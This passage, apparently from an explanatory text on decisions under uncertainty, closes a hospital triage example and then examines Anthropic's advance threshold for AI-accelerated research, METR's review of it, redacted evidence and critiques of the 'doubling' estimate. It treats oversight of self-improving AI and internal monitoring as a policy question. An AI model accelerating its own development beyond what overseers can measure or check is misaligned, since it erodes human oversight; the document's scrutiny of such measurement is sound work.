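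0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 40

before counting the delay. If the effects are spread evenly over five years, waiting loses a twentieth of them and the board still gets 38. But if the hospital wants the system for an epidemic that will last four months, a three-month trial uses up three-quarters of the time. The value falls to 10, and the board should adopt the system at once or not at all. If it waits anyway, patients pay for the delay, although nobody will be able to say which ones.

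Many decisions are also harder to reverse than they look. The hospital can cancel its contract, but if the nurses have stopped practising triage, cancelling won't bring back the old ranking. Running a few shifts each month without the system would keep the nurses in practice and provide a group of patients for comparison.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

A real case from November 2026 shows several of these procedures working together, and some gaps between them. Anthropic's safety policy contains a rule written in advance. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects AI which improves itself to start becoming an issue when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. The rule applies whether Anthropic observes this doubling or only anticipates it, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*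 explains. By the time the company reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Somebody then has to measure the pace. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

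In August Anthropic published another report, which put the speed-up below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

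On 5 November METR also published its estimate of a doubled pace. Five days later Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document published the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about that. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

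The advance rule helped by giving METR a definite claim to test. Without it, the company could have kept describing its progress as fast, and no one could have said that it had passed a line. But a sharp line is hard to apply when the measurement is this uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, AI alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast. Whether the company passed the line could therefore depend on what "doubling" means, even though the danger is the same at 1.8 as at 2.

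Letting expectation trigger the rule is a sensible response to this. It resembles a decision tree whose first exit raises the alarm, which accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses. But the trigger then depends on the judgement of a company with a great deal of money at stake, and nobody can check an expectation when the company announces it. If Anthropic published the pace it expects by a particular date, outsiders could at least score the forecast later.

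METR used a form of averaging too. Rodriguez reports that it repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a speed-up of around two. But these versions share most of their data, so they are closer to one judge asked many times than to many judges. The philosopher Toby Ord identified an error they could share. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR sensibly gave little weight to Anthropic's staff, who estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that they put little effort into their answers, and that a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

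The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that readers could see. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which helps readers know how much they are taking on trust. But because of the removals, the public argument between Ord and Shlegeris ended at a step the audience couldn't inspect, and debate stops working at such a step. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. Because he began with the opposite expectation, his check is stronger evidence than another version of METR's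 own analysis would be.

Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was not slowing development in general. Holding a model back keeps the company's options open because it is easy to reverse, and it prevents some harms. It does little about acceleration if the company's researchers can still use such models to build the next ones. When the November filing announced that the threshold had been met, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to Rodriguez. A hospital board would be in a similar position if it had agreed in advance when to stop a trial but, on reaching that point, still had to discuss what stopping involved.

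Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had promised a few days earlier to publish the company's own analysis and some new safety measures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but arguing that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing everything might cause the acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. Even so, a second team could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and write down its estimate before seeing METR's.
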